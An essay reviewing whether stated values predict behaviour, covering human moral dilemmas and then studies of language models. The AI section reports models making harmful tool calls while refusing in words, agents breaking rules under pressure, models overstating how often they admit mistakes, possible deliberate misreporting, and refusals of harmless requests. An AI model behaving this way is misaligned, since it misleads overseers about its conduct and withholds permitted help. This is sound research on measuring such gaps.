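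This is a good defence of using the dilemmas to study how minds work. It is a much weaker defence of values questionnaires, which are meant to give people different scores. Schwartz's questionnaire, for example, would have failed if everyone had the same score for benevolence.

Colman and colleagues defend the study of moral judgement for its own sake, whether or not people act on their judgements. Another commentary adds that hardly any of us will ever decide who dies, but we constantly judge people who make hard decisions, and we use those judgements to choose friends and politicians. For example, people tend to think badly of someone who would sacrifice one person to save several. So even if an answer to the footbridge dilemma doesn't predict whether the respondent would push, it might predict how they would treat someone who did, which researchers could test without endangering anyone.

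People usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with their strong moral convictions. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, looked for the same pattern with trolley problems and found it only among the minority of participants who thought the scenarios fairly realistic. Among the rest, strong convictions about the trolley were not significantly related to discomfort. Trolley answers may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge others, unless respondents take the story seriously.

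A value can also be a standard that someone accepts and fails to meet. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all say that lying is wrong, and all lie about once a day. Anna feels guilty, sometimes owns up, and supports a rule at work that would make her own lies easier to detect. Ben is furious when others lie to him but always excuses his own lies. Carla says that lying is wrong because people expect her to. Anna clearly has the value she claims, and Ben has it at least as a demand on other people, but a researcher who counted only their lies would conclude that none of the three has it.

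We can tell these three apart only by looking at what else they do and feel. So the first premise is too strict, because an answer can be informative without predicting the act it seems to be about. The mouse experiment may be an example, since students' ratings predicted their doubt and discomfort better than they predicted who pressed the button. The answer still has to predict something, because if Anna felt no guilt, blamed nobody and opposed every rule against lying, it would be hard to say what her standard consisted of. And an employer who wants honest staff needs answers that predict whether people will lie, since it gains little if they lie and feel bad about it.

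### Self-driving cars: forecasts and votes

Surveys about self-driving cars show why it matters how an answer will be used. In research Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues published in 2016, most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but would themselves rather ride in one that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others.

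A manufacturer who used participants' approval of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people as a forecast of sales would lose money. The participants could still have sincerely wanted all cars to behave this way, just as someone can vote for a compulsory water charge without being willing to pay it alone. However, Bonnefon's participants also disapproved of a law that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers, so their answers depended on whether they were asked what is right or what the government should enforce.

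The *Moral Machine*, an online game whose results appeared in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. Players saw a self-driving car that could not stop and chose which of two groups it should kill. They tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones and younger people over older ones. Critics objected that the players were volunteers who didn't represent their countries, and that the game gave them no way to say that a car should ignore people's age. When other researchers offered an option to treat people equally, most participants took it.

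The stronger objections are that anyone could take part and that a popular answer was missing from the options. The objection that the players might have driven differently in a real emergency is much weaker, because they were taking part in something closer to a vote than a driving test.

Some researchers do want to base the rules for cars on what drivers do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, many of them studies of people driving a simulated car. In one study, participants had poor visibility and two seconds to react. More than a third failed to avoid five pedestrians even when they could have done so without hitting anyone else. Eye tracking suggested that they had hardly looked to the side. These results may accurately predict how people drive in an emergency, but a manufacturer who based a car's rules on them would also reproduce the drivers'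 failure to look.

People in driving simulators are also inconsistent about sacrificing themselves. In a study of 189 people, about 70% were willing to die to save five to seven pedestrians. In another, with only 15 participants, nobody was. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe experiments in which people programmed a car instead of driving it. They were more willing to put the driver at risk to protect five pedestrians when they believed others had chosen the same. That makes sense for a vote on a shared rule, because people may reasonably care whether others will accept the same burden.

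A vote on a moral question doesn't have to predict how the voters would behave, so the argument that grave choices can't be tested directly doesn't apply to it. Voters still have to understand the question, and the majority can be mistaken about what is right.

### Grave choices that people already make

Contrary to the second premise, researchers don't need an experiment to find out whether scores predict behaviour if they can study people who already make grave moral choices. Conway points out in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* that people face real sacrificial dilemmas all the time. Judges imprison some people to protect others, police officers use force, and hospital administrators in a pandemic decide who gets treatment.

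Judges would be especially suitable for testing a questionnaire. If a court assigns cases by lot, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants on average, so when one judge's sentences are consistently longer, the reason is probably the judge. Researchers could ask new judges how they weigh an offender's liberty against public safety, then compare the answers with the sentences they pass over the next five years. This would be a *natural experiment*, in which something other than the researcher assigns people to situations more or less at random.

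The choices are grave, and each judge makes hundreds of them, which solves much of the problem with single acts.

This method works badly for choices that people rarely face. Suppose researchers give a questionnaire to 10,000 trainee paramedics, and one in a hundred later has to abandon a patient to save several others. The researchers would then have one act from each of 100 people, but the earlier invented example required single acts from about 130. The emergencies would also differ in ways that affect the decision, such as how many people were hurt and how soon help arrived.

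Judges and paramedics also differ from most people who fill in questionnaires. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study that gave the footbridge dilemma to 60 people, some of them paramedics and fire service commanders. In a simulation, the professionals were no more or less likely than the others to push, but their heart rates rose less and they felt less regret afterwards. The similarity in choices is mildly reassuring, though a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

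Researchers can also ask about the values of people who have already made a grave choice, as psychologists did with people who had hidden Jews from the Nazis. But someone who has risked their life for a stranger may come to value strangers more because of it, and a doctor who has had to withdraw treatment may later find withdrawing it easier to justify. A correlation between answers and past conduct therefore doesn't show that answers given beforehand would have predicted that conduct.

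The footbridge dilemma has hardly any real counterpart. Kahane, replying to Conway, notes that a doctor who actively killed one patient to save five would be committing murder. So we have no record to check people's answers against, but also little practical need to predict who would push. Decisions about sentencing and the allocation of scarce treatment matter far more, and there are records of those.

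### When an artificial choice is enough

The third premise is that using mice and small sums of money changes the choice. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that such differences between an experiment and real life often don't matter. Many experiments are meant to test a theory's predictions about what happens in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen at all, even if rarely, rather than to predict what will happen outside. If the results support the theory, researchers then use it to explain everyday life.

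The result of the mouse experiment, for example, counts against the theory that emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice one for several, even though people don't face a choice between one mouse and five outside a laboratory.

Mook's argument doesn't justify using a score as a forecast. A psychologist can learn from the mouse experiment that a theory of emotion needs revising, but an army could use recruits' treatment of mice to predict which of them would shoot civilians only if it had evidence connecting the two.

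### Pushing a simulated man

Virtual reality seems to offer a closer substitute. Participants wear a headset that shows the bridge, the train and the people on the track, and can push the large man without hurting anyone. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave one group this version and another the usual text. The table shows their results beside those of other studies that Pucci and Gagliardi review.

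| Dilemma | People | Chose to sacrifice one, in text | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, same people answered both | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, first study) | 40 | 20% acceptable, 10% would do it | 70% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, second study) | 60 | 10% acceptable, 10% would do it | 63% |
| Footbridge, with a robotic device for pushing | 40 | 41% | 54% |
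| Footbridge, simulated push in a modified scene | 82 | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge, with reasons for the choice | 107 | 31% | 43% |

In all these studies, more people sacrificed the one person in virtual reality than in text. But the gap for the footbridge dilemma varies too widely to correct written answers with, from about 12 percentage points to more than 50. A comparison of traffic dilemmas in text and virtual reality found minimal differences.

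Francis and colleagues suggest that people who can see the five victims give more weight to the harm of doing nothing. The study of 107 people gives this some support. Participants in virtual reality more often explained their choice by its consequences for the people involved, while those who read the text more often mentioned consequences for themselves. But when other researchers varied how noticeable the deaths of the five were, participants' choices didn't change significantly.

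The procedure may also have encouraged people to push. Before the dilemma, participants in Francis's virtual reality group practised pushing an object when they heard a tone. During the dilemma, a voice told them that they could save the five by pushing the large person, that if they were going to do it they should do it now, and that the choice was theirs. The practice and the prompt to push were strong hints about the experiment's purpose, of the kind Orne described.

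Francis and colleagues asked another 40 people to answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that the joystick itself caused the pushing, but it doesn't rule out the practice task or the voice.

Pushing a simulated man is an answer to a hypothetical question rather than an act in the sense used so far, since nobody falls. The simulation describes the situation in great detail, and the participant answers with a joystick. FeldmanHall's shock experiment gives some reason to think that such detail brings answers closer to real choices, but that experiment included real choices for comparison. For the footbridge, 63% pushed in one simulation and 10% of readers said they would, and we don't know which figure is closer to what people would do on a real bridge.

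Virtual reality may reproduce a pattern from written dilemmas that is weak or absent when the harm is real. When 33 people took part in a simulation at home, using headsets, everyone who had a switch used it, but only 60% of those on the footbridge pushed. Neither the experiment with real meals nor the one with real shocks found a clear difference of this kind. The home sample is so small that its result is only a hint.

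Virtual reality only partly solves the ethical problem. Nobody is killed in a simulation, which removes the main objection to a real trolley experiment. But Pucci and Gagliardi discuss the *Equivalence Principle*, according to which it is wrong to give people an experience in a convincing simulation if it would be wrong to let them have it in reality. Defenders of virtual reality want participants to feel as if they are really killing someone, because otherwise researchers learn little from their choices. The more participants feel that, the more the experience might harm them, so a perfectly realistic simulation would be hard to justify.

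### How realistic does a dilemma have to be?

Bauman and colleagues think that defenders of trolley problems rely too much on Mook. They distinguish *experimental realism* (whether participants take the situation seriously), *mundane realism* (whether it resembles everyday life) and *psychological realism* (whether it sets off the same mental processes as the situations the researcher wants to understand). Mook was willing to give up mundane realism but insisted on psychological realism.

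The question for Bauman and colleagues is whether trolley problems work enough like real moral choices to teach us about them. Geneticists can learn about humans from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both, but they would learn little about human bones, because flies have an outer shell instead of a skeleton.

They suspect the latter, partly because people find the dilemmas funny. In their survey of undergraduates, 63% said they had laughed at least a little at the footbridge version and 33% at the switch version. They argue that people amused by a death aren't fully engaged with it. This is plausible, but people also laugh when uncomfortable, and the survey doesn't show that those who laughed would have answered differently if they hadn't.

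Better evidence comes from two experiments by Joshua Greene and his colleagues. They excluded participants who said they couldn't take the description seriously (5% in one experiment and 12% in the other), but doubts about whether the action would really have the described result still affected the remaining participants' choices. Some people who refused to push the man may have thought it wouldn't work, in which case their refusal is weak evidence about their values.

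A more familiar setting isn't necessarily enough. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on research into aggression, argues that results carry over to other situations if participants give their actions the same meaning there, however unusual the laboratory looks. It adds that only evidence can settle whether they do. This is a problem for Mook's defence. To know whether pushing an imaginary man involves the same mental processes as a real sacrifice, researchers would need to study people making real sacrifices, which the artificial dilemma was supposed to make unnecessary.

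Bauman and colleagues recommend keeping the conflict but changing the story. For example, an engineer may have to weigh a product's benefits to many against its risk to a few, and a manager may have to decide whom to lay off. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* similarly sets its dilemmas in the pandemic. Participants may find such cases easier to believe. More importantly, people really face them, so researchers can compare the answers with what engineers, managers and doctors do.

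### Real stakes in the laboratory are not real life

A real choice in an experiment might not settle the matter even if ethics allowed it, although the argument about grave choices also assumes that it would. Levitt and List (2007) give reasons for this doubt in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* In their model, people's choices depend not only on money but also on how closely others are watching, the context, and how researchers select the participants and tasks. All of these can differ between an experiment and ordinary life, even when the payments are real.

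Their model also predicts that financial concerns become more important relative to moral ones as the stakes rise. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, they therefore expect experiments with small sums to overstate how altruistically people would behave with more at stake. Experimenters can control the payments and the wording of the instructions, but not the past experiences and social norms that participants bring with them.

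These points concern the level of generosity. Other economists have tested rank agreement by comparing people's choices in several sharing games with their helpfulness in the field and their own reports of their past behaviour. The games predicted both poorly. This may be partly because a single game is as unreliable a measure as a single button press, but researchers use this kind of incentivised choice to check questionnaires.

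Laboratory effects don't always carry over to the field either. Mitchell (2012) compared laboratory and field results in several areas of psychology. In a passage that Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes, he reports that laboratory results from organisational psychology predicted field results most reliably, while effects from social psychology most often changed sign. Large effects held up better than small and medium ones. Most experiments on moral choices belong to social psychology or are close to it, which is some reason to doubt that their results will carry over.

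Ethical limits on experiments are only part of the reason we can't validate questionnaires about grave choices. Even if an ethics committee allowed a lethal trolley experiment, participants would be making a single choice in an unfamiliar place, with a researcher watching and someone else responsible for the arrangement. We might learn little from their behaviour about what a soldier or a surgeon would do.

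If behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, some of the evidence against questionnaires is weaker too. A questionnaire that fails to predict who will shock a mouse might still predict who will help a neighbour, but anyone who wants to use it would have to show that it does.

### The version that survives

The argument doesn't count against all values questionnaires. It doesn't apply when researchers use the answers to study how people judge, or when governments treat them as votes. It also fails for grave choices that people make often and that are recorded, such as sentencing, although few researchers seem to have used such records to test moral questionnaires.

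The lack of a direct test matters when a questionnaire is used for the narrower purpose of forecasting what a particular person would do in a grave situation that few people ever face. Researchers can't stage the situation, a simulation leaves out the harm, and too few comparable cases occur naturally. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the person would do, however carefully psychologists have written the questions.

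We can't reliably extrapolate from smaller stakes to graver choices, because the gap between hypothetical and real behaviour has not been stable in the results so far. In dictator games, the gap grew with the sum, and in sacrificial dilemmas it went in opposite directions for mice and meals. If answers predicted conduct equally well when people could lose £1, £5 and £500, it would be reasonable to expect something similar for graver choices. As it is, the error with a life at stake could go in either direction, and we can't estimate its size from the smaller cases.

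## What AI systems say they value and what they do

Researchers can present an AI model with grave choices that they could never stage for people, because nobody needs to be harmed. If a simulation gives the model the same text it would receive in real use, the model will respond in the same way, unless something in the text reveals that it is a test. Researchers can therefore compare a model's stated values with what it does in thousands of situations, including some that involve blackmail. Many have done so since 2025, though what they call behaviour is often the model's answer to another hypothetical scenario.

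### Answers and acts that are both text

The AI systems in these studies are *large language models*, programs that generate text in response to other text. If someone asks a model whether deception is wrong, it generates an answer. If a company connects the same model to an email account, the model sends a message by generating a *tool call*, which is text in a fixed format that other software carries out. The same process produces the answer and the act, which differ in what happens to the text afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts tool calls, and code that a model writes and runs, as behaviour. Completing a task, advising a user and moving money in a simulated game are also acts in this sense.

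A model can even say one thing and do another within a single response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, or about 1,440, the model took a harmful action while refusing in words or objecting on ethical grounds. Someone who read only the words would have recorded a refusal. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, produced about half of these contradictions, and three others made no substantive calls, so the 8.57% depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

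*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asked each model, as an outside observer, what would be right in a scenario, then put it into a matching scenario as the agent and logged its action. This applies the human distinction between judgement and action to models, with each model's own judgement as the standard for its action.

Models are much easier to question repeatedly than people, because a model can start afresh each time, while people would get bored and remember their earlier answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) put 300 items to each of 25 models 30 times, collecting 225,000 answers. Researchers can also repeat the behavioural tests, so they rarely have to draw conclusions from a single act, as they did with the students and the mice.

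Developers directly train how AI systems answer. They start with a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after this further training. The trained versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. These scores alone don't show whether the training made the models behave more agreeably or only taught them how an agreeable assistant describes itself.

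A model's answers can also change with its *system prompt*, the instructions that a company using the model can add before the conversation. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, an authoritarian system prompt made most models switch from disagreeing to agreeing with the test's statements. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes how one model can adopt personas with radically different preferences. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, an evil persona's preferences were opposite to those of the normal assistant, although one internal representation helped to predict the choices of both. A values score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and may not describe a product that uses the same model with a different prompt.

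### How stable the answers are

Both people's and models' answers change somewhat with wording and order. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports models' scores on two versions of a Norwegian *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, one in which 1 was the lowest rating on the six-point scale and one in which it was the highest. Scores could differ between the versions, and the researchers had no way to tell which were closer to the truth, so they averaged them, leaving out models that failed the attention checks.

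Averaging a model's scores on the normal and reversed scales corrects some errors. Suppose a model's consistent answer would be 4, but it tends to pick a digit one higher than it should. It answers 5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it should answer 3 but answers 4, which converts back to 3. The average is then 4. But a model that always picks 5, whatever the digit means, scores 5 on one scale and 2 on the other. Its average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion, although the model has expressed no opinion.

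The order of the options doesn't always matter much. In *AuAu*, reversing the order changed average scores by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But researchers have to check this for each questionnaire. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that an apparent difference in values can't be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it.

Comparisons seem to give more stable results than ratings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible recipients of donations, and separately had them rank 36 of the recipients in one go. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and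 these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The preferences were also *transitive*, meaning that if a model preferred A to B and B to C, it generally preferred A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the same test to pairs of moral wrongs, and shows each pair in both orders because models tend to favour the option in a particular position.

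Some of this stability may come from forcing the model to choose. A model with only a slight preference between two charities still has to name one, and repeating the question can produce a stable ranking from a 52 to 48 split. The models in Slama's study often refused to compare recipients, so the researchers made responses begin with a statement of compliance and retried up to 100 times. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how such methods affect the measured gap between what models state and what they choose.

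A stable ranking also may not reflect a model's values. The same five models could rank recipients alphabetically almost without error, but that wouldn't show that they prefer recipients whose names come first.

### Actions that are only written options

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the "word" question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The "deed" question casts the model as a summer camp counsellor and asks whether it will organise an obstacle race or a team challenge. Random answers would match half the time. Across 12 models, the share of pairs with matching answers ranged from 49% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 76% for GPT-4 Turbo.

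If both options are about equally common, 76% corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 and 49% to almost no correlation. The correlation of 0.52 is similar to the one Kraus found for people's attitudes to a specific behaviour. But the "deeds" are what a model says it would do in a vignette, and some of the questions are poorly suited to a model. One is whether making its parents proud has been a main goal in its life, and the matching deed is to accept a job they would like. A quarter of each model's average comes from questions on macroeconomics, which test knowledge rather than values.

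Xu and colleagues conclude that training models to be assistants makes the inconsistency worse. Their figures offer mixed support. The share of matching answers rose in three of the five models they tested before and after training, but a second score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each option, fell in all five. A base model that gives every option a probability near 50% scores almost perfectly on this second measure because it has no preference to contradict.

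Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used 56 of Schwartz's values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany. Seven models first said whether they agreed with each value, then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The main measure was

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and *b* and *c* are the two kinds of mismatch. The scores ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, which sounds like widespread self-contradiction. But F1 ignores cases in which the model endorsed the value both times, and those were by far the most common. Only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs were mismatches. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

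Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst model, imply roughly the following:

| | Chose the action expressing the value | Chose the action against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,816 | 36 | 5,852 |
| Disagreed with the value | 1,385 | 155 | 1,540 |
| Total | 7,201 | 191 | 7,392 |

The model rejected a value in 21% of its statements but in under 3% of its choices, so it failed mainly on level agreement. Its statements and choices still showed some rank agreement, with a correlation of about 0.24, compared with about 0.48 for GPT-4o mini.

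Some mismatches aren't clear contradictions. One model disagreed with "social power" when asked about work in India, then chose an action in which it made decisions for its team, delegated tasks and enforced deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would call that ordinary management.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, call a general principle a *stated preference* and a choice in a concrete scenario a *revealed preference*. Economists usually reserve the second term for real choices, but here both are stated answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise compares self-ratings with choices in short scenarios. The two were inconsistently related, and for several traits a higher self-rating went with less of the corresponding behaviour. Such studies can show that a model applies its principles unevenly, but it might apply them differently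 again when it can use tools.

### Behaviour that researchers could observe

Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores of 12 trained models with their behaviour in tasks from psychology experiments. In a card game, the models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. In a test of conformity, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. About 24% of the associations between scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these significant associations, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

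The second figure is weaker evidence about prediction than it seems, because it counts only relationships that run in the same direction as in people. Extraverted people, for example, tend to take more risks. If models with high extraversion scores reliably took fewer, the score would predict their behaviour well but would count as a failure here. The figure of 24% is also well above the 5% of significant results that chance should produce, although repeated runs of a few models can make chance differences look significant. The results are good evidence against interpreting a model's extraversion score as one would a person's, but weaker evidence that the scores predict nothing.

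A second experiment tested whether prompts that change a model's questionnaire scores also change its behaviour. When Han and colleagues instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply. Agreeable people tend to give in to others, so the models should also have changed their answers more often when a user disagreed, but most versions of the prompt barely increased how often they did. A persona with strong self-control raised the models' self-control scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game. A company that checked such a prompt only with a questionnaire would have thought it changed the model's behaviour.

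Questionnaires for people ask about parties and moods, so they may be the wrong instrument for models. Contreras wrote new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 open-ended responses, which 151 people rated for the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, although the correlation for verbosity was 0.40.

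With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so this study could have missed a moderate link for any single trait. But the plausible range for the average correlation, −0.07 to 0.18, rules out a strong link overall. Measurement error, which can hide a real link in studies of people, doesn't explain this result. The answers contained little of it, and correcting for error in the ratings left four of the five correlations near zero.

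*AgentHabit* (2026) tests level agreement with everyday tasks. Fourteen models described how they typically behave, ten times each, and researchers compared the descriptions with records of their work:

| Behaviour | Share of self-descriptions | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Openly admits a mistake when correcting it | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Delivers a complete, usable result | 97.9% | 57.0% |

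The models were instructed to describe their typical rather than ideal behaviour. An open admission was the most common response in the self-descriptions of all 14 models, but the most common actual behaviour for only one.

Even when stated commitment nearly matches overall behaviour, the answers may not help identify the failures. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked AI agents how committed they were to following the rules, then put them under pressure to break them. Every agent expressed a strong commitment in every run, but 2.9% to 6.2% of runs ended in a violation, depending on the model. Because the answers never varied, their rank correlation with behaviour is undefined, and they couldn't distinguish the runs that would fail from the rest. LaPiere's hotel study had the reverse problem, because the hotels' behaviour hardly varied. A more specific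 question, such as what the rules require in that situation, might have distinguished the runs better, but the paper didn't test one.

Games with simulated payoffs give a more mixed result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used those estimates to predict their choices in the final round of each game, where no later decisions could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of the errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

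### Asking a model to predict itself

People can predict what they would do by remembering what they did before, but a model usually has no record of its other conversations, so it isn't obvious what its predictions about itself are based on. Blandfort and Pawar tested such predictions in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) against nine measures of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They studied 12 models, counting three frontier models twice, with and without extra reasoning.

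One measure is how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user objects, calculated separately for each school or university subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict these rates, then correlated its predictions with the measured rates across subjects. This tests whether a model's predictions rank the subjects in the same order as its behaviour does. The table shows averages over all the measures and models.

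| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about capable AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
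| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing a model the questions made its answers fit behaviour better, but asking it about itself gave no improvement. Each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at recognising which tendencies were their own.

The score in the first row is so low partly because some models predicted that they would never do anything wrong. A constant prediction of 0% can't rank situations, so it scored zero. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Epley and Dunning's students similarly expected to buy more daffodils than their peers, and knew more about people in general than about themselves.

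Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment where direct questions had failed, but it didn't help, which makes it less likely that the models are simply hiding what they know about their own behaviour. They suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants generally behave, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own behaviour. They accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

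Other experiments have found real self-knowledge, at least of habits that researchers deliberately trained into a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code. The model could then state that the code it writes is insecure, though nobody had trained it to say so. Binder and colleagues found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues produced this self-awareness with a very small change to a model, but found that it was specific to particular tasks.

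These results conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's less than they appear to. A model that has just learned to write insecure code has one strong new habit to report. How often it gives in to users depends on thousands of different conversations, and no single computation inside the model has to represent that rate. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users 30% of the time and learns to report 30%. If the training also lowers the rate to 20%, the report is correct only for the model as it was before training.

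### Preferences that do predict behaviour

The best evidence that stated answers predict behaviour comes from Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured which recipients each model preferred, then asked it for help in separate conversations that didn't mention its preferences. This tests how closely each model's stated ranking of the recipients matches the ranking implied by its behaviour in those conversations.

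| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give such advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant link in two |
| Completing complex tasks with tools | no significant effects |

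The correlations shrink as the behaviour becomes less like the question, much as Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would predict. Asking "Which do you prefer?" about two names is nearly the same as asking "Which should I give to?" about them. But giving advice is a real act for an assistant, since users may follow it. The refusals are more surprising, because a user whose cause the model ranked low would have had more trouble getting an answer without knowing why.

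The correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 for reading questions are less alarming than they look, because the differences in accuracy were small. Each model answered thousands of questions for each of the 72 recipients, and with that much data, even a tiny advantage for preferred recipients can produce a high rank correlation.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a similar limit. In a post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers mention disturbing rankings in which the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. The researchers then made preferred outcomes the prize in a competition, to see whether the models would work harder for them, but the preferences did not act as incentives. One commenter objected that it is hard to make lives depend on an essay without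 making the task unrealistic. The reply was that a more explicit task would hint at what the researchers wanted and the models would respond to the hint, a worry Orne also had about his students.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task with several steps depended on who would receive the resulting donation. This doesn't have to conflict with Slama's null result, because a model can persist for longer without succeeding more often.

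Choices in vignettes may also predict behaviour better than general statements do. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set 16 values, such as privacy and care, against each other. The priorities revealed by these choices predicted risky choices in the dilemmas and risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test. The HarmBench result is more important because the other compares vignettes with vignettes. Slama and colleagues point out that the HarmBench result concerns differences between models, so it may help in choosing a model but does not show when that model will misbehave.

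The studies differ in what they compare:

| Study | Behaviour | Only another vignette? | Agreement tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Choice in an imagined situation | Yes | Rank, across questions |
| Shen and colleagues | Choice between two written actions | Yes | Rank and level, across values and settings |
| Han and colleagues | Card game, conformity and other tasks | No, but with imaginary stakes | Rank; effect, for personas |
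| Contreras | Open-ended responses | No | Rank, between models |
| *AgentHabit* | Conduct in everyday tasks | No | Level |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Nine behavioural tests | Mostly not | Rank and level, across situations |
| Slama and colleagues | Advice, refusals, performance | No | Rank, across recipients |
| Chiu and colleagues | Risky choices; HarmBench | Yes for the first, no for the second | Rank, between models |

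### Values read from real conversations

Researchers can also study how people use a model instead of giving it a questionnaire. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, identified the values a model expressed in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) shows one way to label such values. A second model reads the assistant's messages and picks values from a list that includes honesty, privacy, humour and deception. Its instructions are to look for values that the assistant supports in the user, promotes through its own choices or brings in when it redirects a request.

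This method avoids several problems of questionnaires. The users want help rather than data, so their questions don't hint at a hypothesis. The conversations cover many kinds of behaviour, which is what Fishbein and Ajzen recommended for measuring a general attitude. And when the model's job is to advise, its messages are the behaviour being measured. But when it also uses tools, labels based on its messages can miss what it does, as when models wrote refusals but also made harmful tool calls.

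The values a model expresses also depend on what people ask it. Suppose two models behave identically, expressing honesty in 10% of medical conversations and 2% of programming ones. If half of the first model's conversations are medical and the rest are about programming, honesty appears in 6% of them. If only a tenth of the second model's are medical, it appears in 2.8%. The first model would seem about twice as committed to honesty only because its users ask about medicine more often. Comparing conversations on the same subject would help, though users of different models may also phrase the same request differently.

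The labels may contain errors that are hard to notice, because the labeller is usually a language model too. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Two models' judgements of responsiveness can agree without either matching human judgement. For the same reason, agreement between a model's stated values and the values another model identifies in its conversations would be weak evidence.

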